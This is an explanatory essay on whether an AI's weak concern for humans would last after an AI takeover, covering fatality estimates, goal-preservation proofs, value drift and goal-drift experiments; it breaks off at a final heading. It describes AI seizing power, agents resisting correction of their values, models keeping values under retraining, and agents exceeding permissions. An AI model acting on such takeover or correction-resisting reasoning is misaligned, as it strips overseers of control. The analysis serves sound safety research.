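# Would an AI's weak concern for humans last after it took control?

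## The question and where it comes from

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which AI systems gain effectively all power over the world, against their developers' intentions and in a way humans cannot reverse. People who worry about takeover mostly worry about misaligned AI, which pursues goals its developers did not mean to give it. Most writing on takeover is about how likely it is and how to prevent it. A smaller debate is about what would happen to people afterwards, and much of it concerns the possibility that the AI would care about humans a little.

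Suppose an AI has taken control of the world's factories, power stations and remaining armies. Nobody can retrain it or switch it off, and nobody can bargain with it because it can take anything a person might offer. It has many goals that have nothing to do with people, but it also weakly wants people to be all right. At first, that weak concern could be enough for it to let eight billion humans live, because doing so would take few of its resources. It is less clear what happens to the concern over the following centuries, as the AI thinks over its goals, rewrites parts of itself and builds new systems to carry on its work.

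*Partial concern* is a real but weak preference for humans faring well, held alongside stronger preferences for other things. An AI that treats people well only because doing so is useful has no partial concern, and its behaviour will change when the usefulness ends. The definition depends on how the AI chooses, so it applies whether or not the AI feels anything. The *weight* of a preference, written w, is how much it counts against the agent's other preferences when the agent chooses.

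An *external check* is anyone outside the AI who can notice a change in its values and correct it or penalize the AI for it. Today's systems have many, such as developers who retrain them and customers who complain. Takeover removes the human ones. In *reflection*, an agent examines its own values, settles conflicts among them, and may revise them. People do something like this when they decide that an old grudge is beneath them. A *successor* is a later system that an AI builds, trains or turns itself into, and that inherits its power.

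A value is *unanchored* if nothing inside or outside the agent would restore it once it weakened. Accurate beliefs, by contrast, are anchored. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argued in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that superintelligent AI built with present methods would kill everyone. *Reflection and Self-Modification Make It All Harder*, a page in the book's online supplement, describes an AI that keeps mispredicting biology experiments. Better predictions help with almost any goal, so the AI has strong reason to fix the fault. Its other goals give it no such reason to restore a faint preference for human welfare. If that preference faded, the AI would have slightly more resources for those goals. Inside the AI, only the preference itself and the AI's views about which preferences it ought to have might preserve it.

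### Why a small concern could be enough

In 2023, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued for taking small amounts of caring seriously, in a long exchange with Soares on LessWrong, a public forum where much of the AI safety field debates. He was objecting to the confident claim that a misaligned AI would care so little about people that it would rather use their atoms for something else.

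Christiano's starting point is that humans care somewhat about what other creatures want, even creatures with no power. A person who cares about cows cares, at least a bit, about cows getting what they want, and not only about having pleasant cow-like things around. Humans do kill cows, but to get something they want more, not for arbitrarily trivial reasons. Christiano thought humanity would collectively spend far more than a millionth of its resources on protecting the preferences of whatever weak agents happened to exist.

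Christiano then compared this with the view of his opponents, who, as he understood them, were about 90% sure that an AI would have less than a trillionth of this sort of kindness. Humans are the only smart minds anyone has observed, and they show more than a millionth. Expecting a million times less from an AI requires a strong reason to think humans are unusual, and Christiano could not find one. Kindness at such low levels uses almost none of an agent's resources, so evolution and training put little pressure on it to disappear. Preferences also tend to be messy, and a mind with many loosely related preferences is more likely to have a kind one.

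Christiano considered the obvious objections. One is that nobody knows how to align an AI, but he noted that kind humans evolved without anyone trying to make them kind. Another is that kindness may be a human quirk, so that expecting it in an AI is like expecting an AI to like art because humans do. Christiano answered that any species about to build a powerful AI has reason to wonder whether the AI will be kind, so humans did not pick the question because of something special about themselves. He added that AI systems learn by imitating human writing, in a setting that rewards pleasing people, which seems at least as promising a start as the one evolution gave humans.

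One observed case is weak evidence for any particular expectation that AIs will care about humans. It is better evidence against near-certainty that they won't, and Christiano mostly used it that way. He also acknowledged that evolution shaped human kindness while humans were still fairly unintelligent, whereas developers keep training an AI as it gets smarter. He agreed that if they train it long enough in situations where kindness is a serious liability, it will eventually lose that kindness. This concerns training before any takeover, but it implies that an AI could have a little kindness at one stage and lose it later.

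He still put the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people at about 50%, and he thought that letting one happen would be a grave and irreversible decision, probably a mistake even if billions did not die. Soares coined the term *pseudokindness* for a small willingness to satisfy the preferences of weaker agents that already exist, and he doubted that an AI's version of it would do people much good. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, doubted that it would last once the AI had thought hard about it.

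### The price of sparing people

Even a tiny w could be enough for an AI to keep humans alive, because doing so may take an even smaller share of its resources. Ryan Greenblatt made a rough estimate of that share in 2025 in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, published by Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation that studies, among other things, how to keep control of AI systems that may be misaligned. He counts a case as takeover only if misaligned AIs seize effectively all power, not if they acquire it through deals with humans that they mostly honour.

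Greenblatt thinks an AI with no motive to keep humans alive would kill them as a by-product of industrial growth, perhaps by boiling the oceans or taking the biosphere apart for energy and materials. Sparing them would delay that growth slightly, probably by less than a month and very likely by less than a year. Because the universe is expanding, the delay would put some distant galaxies permanently out of reach, a loss Greenblatt estimates at probably well under one billionth of the resources the AIs would eventually have. Keeping the Earth in good condition would take more resources than keeping people in shelters, though still probably under a billionth. Keeping people only as uploads (digital copies of their minds running on computers) might take more like a trillionth.

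A simplified calculation shows what this does to w. Let c be the share of its resources that the AI gives up by sparing people. Suppose human survival counts for w in its choices and all its other goals together count for 1 − w, and suppose the AI measures success at those other goals by the share of all reachable resources it can devote to them. Sparing people then gains w and costs (1 − w)c, so the AI spares them when

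w > (1 − w)c,

which for small w is very nearly w > c. With c at a billionth, a weight of one part in a million is a thousand times more than it needs to be.

Greenblatt thinks it about 85% likely that AIs would have at least a small motivation to keep humans alive, whatever its source. An AI might care about people itself, or it might expect others to reward it for sparing them. The reward could come, for example, from aliens it meets later, or through acausal trade, a bargain reached purely by reasoning with distant parties it never meets. In a later comment under *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, having become a bit less optimistic, he estimated the two sources separately. He gave about 35% to the AI itself caring enough to spend more than a ten-billionth of its resources on keeping humans alive. He gave about 75% to trade providing an incentive of that size, provided that AIs care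 about such trade and nobody offers more for a different outcome. By his estimates, then, partial concern in the sense defined above is less likely than not.

He takes about a fifth off the original 85% for cases where the AI has a small motivation to save people but doesn't save them. The AI might be so impatient that even a month's delay matters a lot to it. Several AIs might be racing each other, so that none can risk pausing. Or the AI might never get round to saving people, just as people and large organisations rarely get round to very minor priorities, even when they take very little effort. That leaves roughly 70%. He then adjusts for a few other things, chiefly the chance that the AI's motivation is large, and ends with about a 25% chance that industrial growth kills a high fraction of humanity.

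Killing many people might also make the takeover easier, and there is a small chance that the AI actively wants people dead, or wants to alter them so drastically that it amounts to the same thing. Taking all these dangers together, Greenblatt guesses a 25% chance of extinction, and that about 35% of people die in the other 75% of cases. The expected death toll is therefore about half of all people (0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35). This is an average of the possible outcomes, weighted by how likely each is, not a forecast that half of humanity will die. He describes his notes as low-effort and the topic as very speculative, so the numbers deserve little trust.

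John Clark Levin thinks such an average is misleading. He expects either few people or nearly everyone to die, because people who saw that their habitat was about to disappear would fight, and the AI would then either lose or exterminate them. He estimates about 89% expected fatalities, conditional on takeover. He thinks an outcome in between would require an AI that prefers living humans just strongly enough to choose a less efficient, bloodless route to power, but too weakly to avoid killing billions by accident afterwards. His objection matters more for whether weak concern would get people through the takeover than for whether it would protect them in the years that follow.

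Greenblatt does not separately estimate the chance that an AI has a motivation at takeover and later loses it. His deductions all cover cases where the motivation exists but does not change what the AI does. However, his definition of extinction extends to 300 years after takeover, which is presumably enough time for an AI to reconsider its values and replace itself repeatedly.

He appeals to reflection once, to argue that an AI is less likely to act on a hostile preference left over from training. He thinks that on reflection it would probably endorse something less specific than wanting to do particular things to the people now alive. But a wish to keep those same people alive is just as specific. If reflection tends to remove narrow preferences about present-day humans, it is hard to see why it would remove only the hostile ones.

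### Four ways the hope can fail

The hope that a small concern will protect people can fail in four different ways, and it helps to keep them apart.

An AI that takes control may never have cared about humans at all. One reader of the Redwood Research notes put the chance that an AI would get such a preference from training at about 1%, because he thought an alignment effort good enough to instil real care for humans would also have been good enough to prevent the takeover. Christiano would reject the premise that such care requires an alignment effort, since humans became kind without one.

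The AI's other preferences may outweigh its weak concern for humans. The calculation above assumed that the AI thinks in shares of its resources, which a commenter under the *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* disputed. Suppose the AI instead values galaxies one at a time, each for its own sake. If a billion are within reach, a billionth of them is still a whole galaxy, with a hundred billion stars, and the AI would give it up for humans only if it wanted them alive more than it wanted the galaxy. Similarly, a shopper who values peaches at $5 and apples at five cents buys only peaches, rather than putting 1% of his budget into apples. Greenblatt replied that by a small motivation he means a willingness to give up something like a billionth or a trillionth of one's resources, however rich one turns out to be. He said that people often have attitudes like this, and that even someone fairly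 utilitarian probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain one more galaxy. The commenter thought it strange to expect the same of a superintelligence. Nobody in the exchange had evidence about which form an AI's caring would take, so the condition w > c describes what kind of caring would be enough but leaves open whether an AI would have it.

The AI may have the concern at takeover and lose it later. It might decide on reflection to drop the concern, or build a successor that lacks it. The concern might also fade through *value drift*, a change in what an agent values that its earlier self did not aim at or would not have approved. This risk is somewhat reduced because sparing people takes few resources, and far fewer once the early rush of expansion is over. Greenblatt estimates that, for a patient AI, leaving humanity a whole star in the long run would use far less than 10⁻²⁰ of all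 galactic resources. A concern that began at one part in a million could therefore shrink a hundred-trillion-fold and still be strong enough to justify leaving humanity the star. But it could not shrink to nothing, and it would still have to outweigh any preference the AI had for doing something else with the people themselves.

Alternatively, the concern may keep its full weight but shift from humans to something else. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, another page of their supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an AI that decides all life forms count nearly equally as people, and so builds a paradise for nematodes, the most numerous animals. By its own standards, this AI still cares about "people" as much as it did before, so the weight w is unchanged.

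The question is whether an AI's weak concern for humans would later disappear or shift to something else. It assumes that the AI cares a little on the day it takes over, and that caring a little is enough on that day. Yudkowsky and Soares are still pessimistic, and write in *Won’t AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?* that any scraps of humane goals engineers had put into an AI might be "undone in an afternoon" if it reflected and found that it would rather have other goals. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who joined the 2023 exchange on LessWrong, expects by contrast that an AI with any kindness in it before it began to remake itself would steer the process towards something recognisably kind, because agents don't knowingly put themselves through changes whose results would horrify them.

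## Why an agent would try to keep its present values

The argument behind Ngo's expectation is about fifteen years older than the exchange he joined. An agent deciding whether to change its values has to use its present values to decide. If it wants humans to be all right, it can foresee that a later version of itself without that wish would do less for them, which is a reason not to change. The resulting tendency of an agent to protect its present goals is called *goal preservation*. It is probably the strongest reason to expect a weak concern for humans to outlast a takeover, since it works without any external check.

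The computer scientist Steve Omohundro gave the argument its best-known form in "The Basic AI Drives" (2008). He expected almost any sufficiently intelligent system, whatever its goals, to show a few common tendencies, including a tendency to preserve those goals. *Instrumental succession*, an article on the gradual transfer of agency to AI, points out that by "drive" he meant a tendency and not a conscious urge. The philosopher Nick Bostrom later restated the list as the *instrumental convergence thesis*, which holds that agents with very different final goals have reason to pursue many of the same intermediate ones. For example, someone who wants a boat and someone who wants to endow a hospital both have reason to save money. Goal preservation is one of these intermediate goals because nearly any goal is more likely to be achieved if someone keeps pursuing it.

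### From argument to proof

Omohundro made his argument in words, and Hibbard (2012) gave a mathematical version in *Model-based Utility Functions*. His main worry was self-delusion, in which an agent that scores its success by what it observes could get a high score by tampering with its own observations. Hibbard proposed that the agent score its success by its model of the world instead, and he used his dogs to explain the difference. He can't see them, but he believes they are resting in the kitchen, and he is content. Because he wants the dogs to be well, and not just to see pleasant sights of them, he has reason to avoid anything that would mislead him about them.

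An agent that can rewrite itself might still change its *utility function*, the rule by which it assigns a number to how well things are going, so that delusion counts as success. Hibbard's Proposition 4 rules this out under certain assumptions. In his model, the agent's *policy*, its rule for choosing, produces at each step an action and the policy that the agent will use at the next step, which can be the same or different. The agent scores each option by the utility it expects over the whole future, using its present utility function.

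The proof is by contradiction. If replacing the policy ever scored strictly higher than keeping it, the replacement would have to do strictly better than the original after at least one possible next observation. But after any observation, the original policy by definition picks the highest-scoring combination of action and next policy, and its options include everything the replacement could pick. So the replacement cannot do better, and the original never replaces itself.

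Hibbard assumed that the agent discounts the future at a constant rate, that the environment can neither read nor alter the agent's program, and that the agent changes its policy only for a strict improvement. He defended the last assumption by asking why an agent would bother to change itself for no gain. The Gödel machine, Jürgen Schmidhuber's hypothetical program that can rewrite any part of its own code, follows the same rule. It makes a rewrite only after proving that the rewrite is better by its present utility function. But if a change made no difference to an agent, the agent would stay as it was only because Hibbard had assumed it would. He also cautioned that no proof can guarantee how a physical machine will behave, since the machine might make a mistake or fail to stop other agents from corrupting it.

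### An agent that chooses its next self

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, dropped the rule about ties. They built a model in which an agent is free to keep its goals or discard them, to find out which agents do each.

At each time step in the model, the agent acts and the environment sends back a *percept*, which is whatever the agent observes. A utility function u gives each history of actions and percepts a number between 0 and 1. The agent tries to maximise the total utility over all future steps, where each step counts γ times as much as the one before it and γ is less than 1. All this is standard in reinforcement learning. Everitt and colleagues split each action into two parts, one that affects the world and one that affects the agent. In one version of the model, the second part selects the policy that will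 make the agent's next choice. In the other version, it selects the agent's next utility function. The agent can stay unchanged by selecting its current policy or utility function.

Everitt and colleagues let the agent make any change to itself at any step. No real system has that much power over itself, but they wanted a result that would also cover agents with fewer opportunities to change themselves. They also assumed that utility depends only on what happens in the world, so the agent gets no penalty for changing itself and no reward for staying the same.

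A designer must make two choices about how the agent evaluates possible futures, and can get either wrong. The first is whether the agent scores a future with its current utility function or with the one it will have by then. The second is whether the agent expects its current policy or the modified one to determine its later actions. Everitt and colleagues compared three agents that differ on these points.

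The *hedonistic* agent scores each future moment with the utility function it will have at that moment. By Theorem 14, such an agent does best if it adopts a utility function that gives 1 to everything. It then gets 1 at every step forever, for a discounted total of 1/(1 − γ), the highest possible. Everitt and colleagues imagine an AI that plays chess through a text interface and earns reward for legal moves and wins. It finds a bug that lets it set its utility to 1 by sending a command. After that, it has no further reason to play chess and only needs to make sure that nobody changes its utility function back.

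The *ignorant* agent scores the future with its present utility function, but expects its present policy to keep choosing its actions however it modifies itself. Modifying itself therefore makes no difference to its scores (Theorem 15), so it has no reason to be careful and may damage itself by accident.

The *realistic* agent also uses its present utility function, but expects the modified version of itself to act. Theorem 16, the most important result for goal preservation, shows that if a realistic agent starts out choosing optimally, every policy it later gives itself will also choose optimally, as measured by the original utility function. Suppose the current policy is optimal by that measure, and a possible replacement would choose badly after some percept. Because the agent gives every percept a nonzero probability, the replacement has a strictly lower expected score than keeping the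 current policy, so the current policy will not select it. Whatever it does select is therefore optimal at the next step, and the same reasoning applies to each later step. A realistic chess player would leave the bug alone, because a later self that was satisfied with every move would win fewer games.

Everitt and colleagues concluded that an agent's ability to modify itself is harmless if and only if the agent anticipates what its modifications will do and judges the future by its current utility function. Realistic agents meet both conditions, however they break ties. Hibbard had shown only that an agent could be optimal without changing itself. His result holds even for ignorant agents, which don't anticipate the effects of their modifications, and this suggests that it depended heavily on his rule for breaking ties.

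"Harmless" here means harmless by the original utility function. If that function includes a faint concern for humans, the theorem covers that concern as well as the function's mistakes. Everitt and colleagues noted that a realistic agent will resist designers who try to correct a badly specified utility function. If the agent learns its values by gradually updating that function, it will want to stop the learning. Goal preservation is therefore a problem for anyone trying to correct an AI before a takeover. Afterward, people would depend on it to preserve the AI's concern for them, in whatever strength and form that concern had by then.

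### Does it work for a very weak value?

Hibbard and Everitt proved their results for utility functions in general, so in principle they apply to a function in which human welfare counts for almost nothing. A small calculation makes this easier to believe. Let A be the share of its other aims that the AI achieves, and let H be 1 if humans are looked after and 0 if they are not. The AI's utility is

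U = (1 − w)A + wH.

Looking after humans takes a share c of what the AI could otherwise achieve, as in the earlier calculation. Let k be the further share it gives up by keeping the concern. This might include the computation needed to check plans for their effects on people, the added complexity of each redesign, and safeguards against the concern fading by accident.

If the AI keeps the concern, A is 1 − c − k and H is 1, so U = (1 − w)(1 − c − k) + w. If it drops the concern, its later self spends nothing on humans, so A is 1, H is 0 and U = 1 − w. Keeping the concern wins when

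w/(1 − w) > c + k.

With the earlier figures of 10⁻⁶ for w and 10⁻⁹ for c, and with k at zero, the left side is again a thousand times the right side, so the AI keeps the concern. If it dropped the concern, it would gain a billionth of its other aims but lose the full millionth of weight it gives to humans.

After dropping the concern, the later self would care only about A, score a perfect 1, and have no regrets. A hedonistic agent takes that later satisfaction into account and drops the concern, although it could get the same score with no work by dropping its other aims too and giving itself full marks for everything. A realistic agent ignores that satisfaction because it scores the future with the values it has now.

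When k is zero, the condition for keeping the concern is the same as the condition for acting on it, w > (1 − w)c. So any concern strong enough to make the AI spare people is also strong enough to make the AI keep it. A small weight alone is no reason to drop a value, because it reduces what the AI would lose by dropping the value without giving the AI anything to gain. Yudkowsky and Soares may be right that an AI could undo its humane goals in an afternoon, but a realistic agent would need a reason beyond their small weight to want to.

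If k is 10⁻⁵, the right side is about ten times the left, so the AI does better by its present values if it drops the concern. The concern would need a weight of about one part in a hundred thousand to survive.

Nobody knows what k would be, and 10⁻⁵ is only an illustration. The true value could easily be larger than c, because sparing people affects only one planet, whereas a concern that the AI consults in every decision would slightly reduce what it achieves everywhere. On the other hand, if a billion galaxies are within reach, 10⁻⁵ of them is ten thousand galaxies, which seems a lot to give up to keep a concern for one planet. An AI that wanted to keep the concern could also reduce k, for instance by consulting the concern only in the few decisions that affect people. With w at a millionth, it would be willing to give up at most about a thousand galaxies to do this.

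### What the proofs take for granted

The calculation protects the concern by putting it into one sum with the AI's other aims. Those aims would do slightly better without it, but the AI doesn't judge the change by them alone. An actual AI might not work this way. *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making*, a commentary on whether an AI could choose its own final goals, describes branches of AI research in which a goal is simply a state of affairs that the system either reaches or doesn't, such as having enough paper clips rather than as many as possible. A system of that kind need not have any final goal. The commentary also raises the question of whether intelligence has to involve a utility function. Today's language models are trained on text and feedback, and nobody writes a utility function into them. If an AI's values are inconsistent, they may not settle whether a proposed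 change is better or worse, and how reflection would affect them is then a separate question.

The proofs also assume foresight. Everitt and colleagues gave their agents exact knowledge of what each modification would do, and called relaxing this assumption an important next step. In practice, an AI rebuilding its own mind would face risks. Suppose an upgrade would raise A by g but has a probability p of accidentally wiping out the concern. Ignoring the tiny saving of c, the AI accepts the upgrade when (1 − w)g > pw. With w at a millionth and p at 10%, any gain above about one part in ten million is enough. The AI would accept a hundred such upgrades even though it would foresee that the concern had only about one chance in 38,000 of surviving them all.

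An agent protects each of its values only in proportion to the weight it gives that value. An AI that cared a great deal about people would refuse upgrades that put that care at risk, or devote a lot of resources to making them safer. An AI that gave its concern for people a weight of one millionth would prefer to keep it, but would risk losing it for almost any real improvement. Such risks seem a bigger danger to a weak concern than a deliberate decision to delete it.

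A third assumption is that the agent has no wish to change. In both models, utility depends on the world and not on what the agent is like inside. People, however, often have *meta-preferences*, which are preferences about which preferences to have, and an AI might have them too. It might want its values to be simple, for example, and regard a small leftover concern for one species as clutter. If being rid of the concern is worth m to it, on the same scale as U, it keeps the concern only when

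w > (1 − w)(c + k) + m.

If the agent's concern for humans has a weight w of one millionth, a preference for tidiness with a strength m of two millionths is enough to make it drop the concern. A preference that weak would have no noticeable effect on a strong value.

Other agents can also give an agent a reason to change its values. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018) lists goal preservation among the goals that most agents would share, but notes exceptions where others respond to what an agent's goals are. For example, an agent might change its goals so that it always honours contracts, because others would then be more willing to deal with it. After a takeover, the AI would no longer need anything from humans, so they would not give it this reason to change, but other AI systems might.

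### Does rationality require an agent to keep its goals?

Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (*Philosophical Studies*), object to the argument itself, and not just to its assumptions. They distinguish means-rationality, which is taking suitable means to one's ends, from ends-rationality, which is choosing one's ends for good reasons. The instrumental convergence thesis relies only on means-rationality, because it is meant to hold for any intelligent agent, whatever its ends. But they argue that an agent can give up a goal without failing to take a required means to any goal it has, because the abandoned goal is no longer one of its goals.

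A critic used a slightly simplified version of one of the philosophers' examples against them. In it, Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take two days. She knows that unless she presses a "goal preserve" button on the first day, she will lose the goal overnight and never finish. She paints all through the first day but doesn't press the button. On the second day she no longer wants a blue wall, so she stops. On the philosophers' account, Marian was never irrational, because on each day she did what her goal for that day required.

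A natural objection is that Marian went wrong on the first day, when she still wanted the wall blue and gave up that goal. Southan and his co-authors call this the delay objection. They agree that it is normally irrational for an agent to make sure now that it will later lack the means to its goal. But they make an exception when the missing means is the goal itself, because the failure can then happen only after the agent no longer has the goal.

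The critic replied on LessWrong, where Southan had posted the paper as *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, that people are means-irrational when they fail to take a necessary means to their goal, not whenever they fail to achieve it. If an earthquake knocks down the wall, Marian fails without being irrational. But when she decides not to press the button, she wants the wall blue and knows that pressing the button is necessary, so by the critic's account she is irrational. The critic seems to have the stronger argument. The exception that the philosophers make for goals needs its own justification, and the later timing of the failure does not seem to provide one.

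Philosophers were already arguing about whether rationality constrains how a person's attitudes at different times fit together. Ferrero (2012), in *Diachronic Constraints of Practical Rationality*, observed that the standard examples of rational requirements concern attitudes that a person has at the same time. For example, someone who intends an end and believes that a certain step is necessary for it ought to intend the step. It is less obvious that there are also requirements on attitudes held at different times. The delay objection doesn't depend on such requirements, because Marian's goal, her belief about the button and her decision all occur on the first day.

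Other readers thought that the philosophers' argument worked only for extremely short-sighted agents. One imagined an agent choosing between two actions that each make ten paperclips, one of which also makes the agent want cakes instead. The actions tie if the agent counts only the paperclips it is about to make, but the one that changes its goal is clearly worse if it counts all the paperclips it will make in its lifetime. Another reader added that looking two steps ahead is usually enough to give an agent a reason to keep its goal, with an exception that bears directly on partial concern. Suppose an agent wants to make paperclips and not kill anyone, and killing would not help it make more paperclips at the next step. It then loses nothing by dropping the rule against killing, since it will do the same thing either way.

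An agent that looks further ahead and sees even a slight chance that killing will become useful still has some reason to keep its rule against killing. But if keeping the rule has any drawback, a rule that almost never matters would be among the first things the agent dropped. A rule protecting people who live quietly on one planet, in nobody's way, might almost never matter.

Southan replied that short-sightedness was irrelevant. He claimed only that instrumental rationality does not forbid an agent from giving up a goal, and was not predicting that agents would do so. He agreed that preserving a goal is usually a good way to achieve it, and that an AI might keep its goals for other reasons. He said timing was no longer really the issue and the title was left over from an earlier version of the argument. He thought the real disagreement was about what it is to have a goal.

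Understood this way, the objection does not refute Theorem 16. A realistic agent preserves its goals because it evaluates the whole future with its present utility function, whether or not rationality requires this. But the objection does show that being very intelligent and having goals isn't enough to ensure that an AI will keep those goals. It must also hold them in a certain way. One reader gave the example of Gandhi, who wanted never to commit murder, now or in the future, and so would have resisted becoming someone who was willing to kill.

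The same reader gave three reasons to expect AIs to hold goals in this way: humans roughly do, nobody has a good plan for building very useful AIs that don't, and present AIs seem to do so a little. Southan thought this a strong argument as long as a superintelligence is not totally alien. Tests since 2024 have found some models trying to keep their values under retraining, but a critic in the debate over *Why corrigibility is hard and important* disputed how far such results confirm the older theory.

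Even if AIs generally hold their goals in this way, an AI could hold different values in different ways, so that goal preservation protected all its other goals but not its concern for humans. Its large projects would take centuries, so they would have to be about the future. Its concern for people might instead be a habit from training of treating decently whoever it is dealing with at the moment. In the calculation, H would then count only for the present. By its present values, the AI would lose nothing if it stopped looking after humans next year, and it would gain c + k.

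## What outside correction does, and how present models drift without it

An agent's own efforts to preserve its goals give little protection to a value with a weight of one in a million. Today's AI systems also have external checks. The effect of losing those checks depends on what they contribute now and how far present systems drift without correction.

### What an external check supplies

Someone outside an AI can notice that its conduct has changed, retrain it, penalize it for misconduct, and pass on complaints from the people it treats badly.

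A change in an AI's values is harder to notice from the inside, because the AI will judge the change by its new values. An outsider can still compare the AI with what it was supposed to be. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, relies on this kind of outside check. *Claude's Constitution*, dated January 2026, describes the character Anthropic wants its models to have and asks them not to undermine human oversight during the current period of AI development, placing this even above acting ethically. Anthropic's reason is that current models can do harm because of "mistaken beliefs, flaws in their values, or limited understanding of context". Training is imperfect, so any version of Claude "could turn out to have harmful values or mistaken views", and people must be able to find and correct these before they spread. In *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, the blogger thezvi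 quotes a blunter passage, in which Anthropic says it puts safety first because "we worry that our efforts to give Claude good enough ethical values will fail".

Anthropic put good values into its models on purpose and tests them, but it does not want to rely on those values without human correction. This is a precaution and does not show that the values will go wrong, but a faint concern that an AI picked up by accident deserves less trust than those values do.

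Detection also has limits while humans are in charge. In a LessWrong discussion of *Claude's New Constitution*, a commenter objected that giving an AI complicated goals of its own makes the clearest warning sign unreliable. If an AI is only supposed to follow instructions, a refusal to cooperate means that something is wrong, but an AI that is supposed to have good values might refuse for good reasons.

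Once developers detect drift, they can retrain the model. Researchers are also building smaller-scale forms of correction for AI agents, which carry out long tasks using software tools. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) leaves the working agents unchanged and trains a separate one to supervise them and steer them back to their task. In *A Graph-Based Reinforcement Learning Framework for Structured Drift Diagnosis and Recovery* (2026), a small model works backwards through an agent's record until it finds a stretch where the agent was still on course. It then checks whether software can undo the later actions, and either rolls the agent back or calls in a human operator. The operator is needed because the agent sometimes cannot repair the damage itself, and after a takeover no operator would step in.

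Penalties work even on an agent that cares about nobody. One argument in the debate about kind AIs is that societies look after ordinary people partly because their armies need capable and willing people, and that this habit then spreads to the rest of life. If so, some apparent kindness comes from needing people, and machines that can do soldiers' work remove that need. An AI with partial concern for humans would no longer need them after takeover, so its only remaining motive would be that concern, w.

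The powerful can learn from complaints what they are getting wrong, which the people affected often know best. The Oversight Board, which reviews content decisions at Meta, made this point about Anthropic in *Claude’s Constitution Needs a Bill of Rights and Oversight*. It accepted that Anthropic's aims seemed sincere, but warned from the history of online platforms that aspirations "without recourse and oversight risk leaving users empty handed". An AI that sincerely but only faintly wanted people to be all right, and that nobody could appeal to, would be a more extreme version of the same problem.

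### Did people learn to care because others could object?

In a 2024 LessWrong discussion about whether AIs would be slightly kind, one participant argued that complaints keep a caring person honest and are also how humans learned to care well in the first place.

On this account, caring for someone well takes insight into psychology and morality that people gained over thousands of years of trial and error. Those who suffered from clumsy or domineering care objected, philosophers and scientists took the objections into account, and the next generation did a bit better. This depended on the people receiving care having enough power to make others change. A medieval person who suddenly gained superintelligent power would therefore probably make their loved ones miserable, however much they loved them. Training exposes an AI to far less such pushback, so the participant expected an AI to care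 about humans at best as humans care about animals or cultures, not as they care about their friends.

The medieval tyrant is a thought experiment, and nobody offered historical evidence for it. But the debate does include some real cases of the strong dealing with those who could not push back, most obviously animals. People set aside nature reserves for them, although no animal could demand one. However, a critic of Christiano's argument pointed out that humanity spends much more on meat, cheese and eggs than on protecting animals. Individual attitudes also vary enormously. Saint Francis preached to animals, while Spinoza thought people were entitled to use them as they pleased.

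In the other case, another participant observed that millions of Germans with an ordinary range of views went along when Hitler set out to destroy whole peoples. Presumably most of them were kind to their friends and neighbours, but their kindness did little for people outside that circle, and foreign armies had to stop the killing.

The reserves show that people can be kind in some ways to animals that have no power to object, which fits Christiano's view that people care a little about weak creatures. But this kindness is unreliable, and it takes whatever form suits the people giving it. Pushback seems to matter most for how reliable the concern is and what form it takes, and less for whether it exists.

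The main objection is that AI systems learn from human writing, which already contains the results of this history, including the complaints. An AI might start out with a refined idea of care, just as a child today doesn't have to rediscover that beatings are bad for children. A superintelligent AI could also ask people how they were doing, or predict their objections. It could then have the information that pushback supplies, but it would be under no pressure to act on it. If it gave human welfare a weight of one in a million, it might know exactly what people disliked about their treatment and find most of it not worth fixing.

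### Agents that lose track of their goals

Whether values fade without correction is partly an empirical question. Researchers have measured several kinds of change in present systems, but they measured behavior, which is only indirect evidence about values.

The simplest kind is *goal drift*, in which an agent gradually departs from the goal its user gave it. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) put four language models in charge of a simulated investment fund. Each model had standing instructions to pursue a goal, such as minimising the carbon emissions of the companies in its portfolio. It then received news items and stakeholder emails in favour of the opposite goal, profit, but was never ordered to switch. The drift score was the share of its budget that the agent put into stocks that suited its goal without this pressure, minus the share it put into them under pressure. An agent that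 went from 80% to 60% scored 0.2.

When the instructions only stated the goal, agents told to maximise profit drifted by 0.51 to 0.93, and those told to minimise emissions drifted by 0.25 to 0.37. Adding that this was the agent's "one and only goal" nearly eliminated the drift. In a harder test, agents had to pursue profit for a while as a means of cutting emissions later, then return to cutting emissions. They did worse the longer they pursued profit. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 steps. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was still nearly perfect after 64 steps and more than 90,000 tokens (the short pieces into which models divide text).

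Most of the drift came from inaction. After the detour, agents often bought the right new stocks but failed to sell the wrong ones they already held. When Arike and colleagues replaced the detour with meaningless text of the same length, most of the drift disappeared. When they replaced the agent's own earlier messages with nonsense, agents drifted more as the nonsense accumulated. The agents seemed to copy the pattern of their own past behaviour, though most of the correlations supporting this were not statistically significant.

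If an AI worked anything like this after a takeover, its record would consist almost entirely of projects unrelated to people. It would rarely act on its concern for humans, so that concern would have little past conduct to sustain it. Neglecting humans would be enough for the concern to fade, even if the AI never turned against them.

More recent models drift less under the same pressure. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the pressure test on models including GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and all the newer ones showed essentially no drift over 30 steps. They then had these models take over a run in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted. Many kept drifting, and some identified the right goal but failed to pursue it effectively. After a 32-step detour by GPT-4o mini, only GPT-5.1 consistently returned to zero drift within ten steps.

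In another test, Menon and colleagues changed the goal itself partway through, from profit to emissions. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit, while the version of Claude that reasons before answering switched to the new goal. The models that kept pursuing profit may simply have been continuing what they were doing, although their behavior looks like goal preservation. Like Everitt and colleagues, Menon and colleagues warned that agents that hold on to their goals may be harder to correct.

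Drift is often systematic. In *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (2026), researchers ran agents four times on the same tasks and recorded when they exceeded their permissions. Among tasks where an agent overstepped at least once, it overstepped in about 83–86% of runs. If an AI replaced human checks by having copies of itself check each other, copies that make the same mistake under the same conditions would be poor at catching it.

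### Characters that slip

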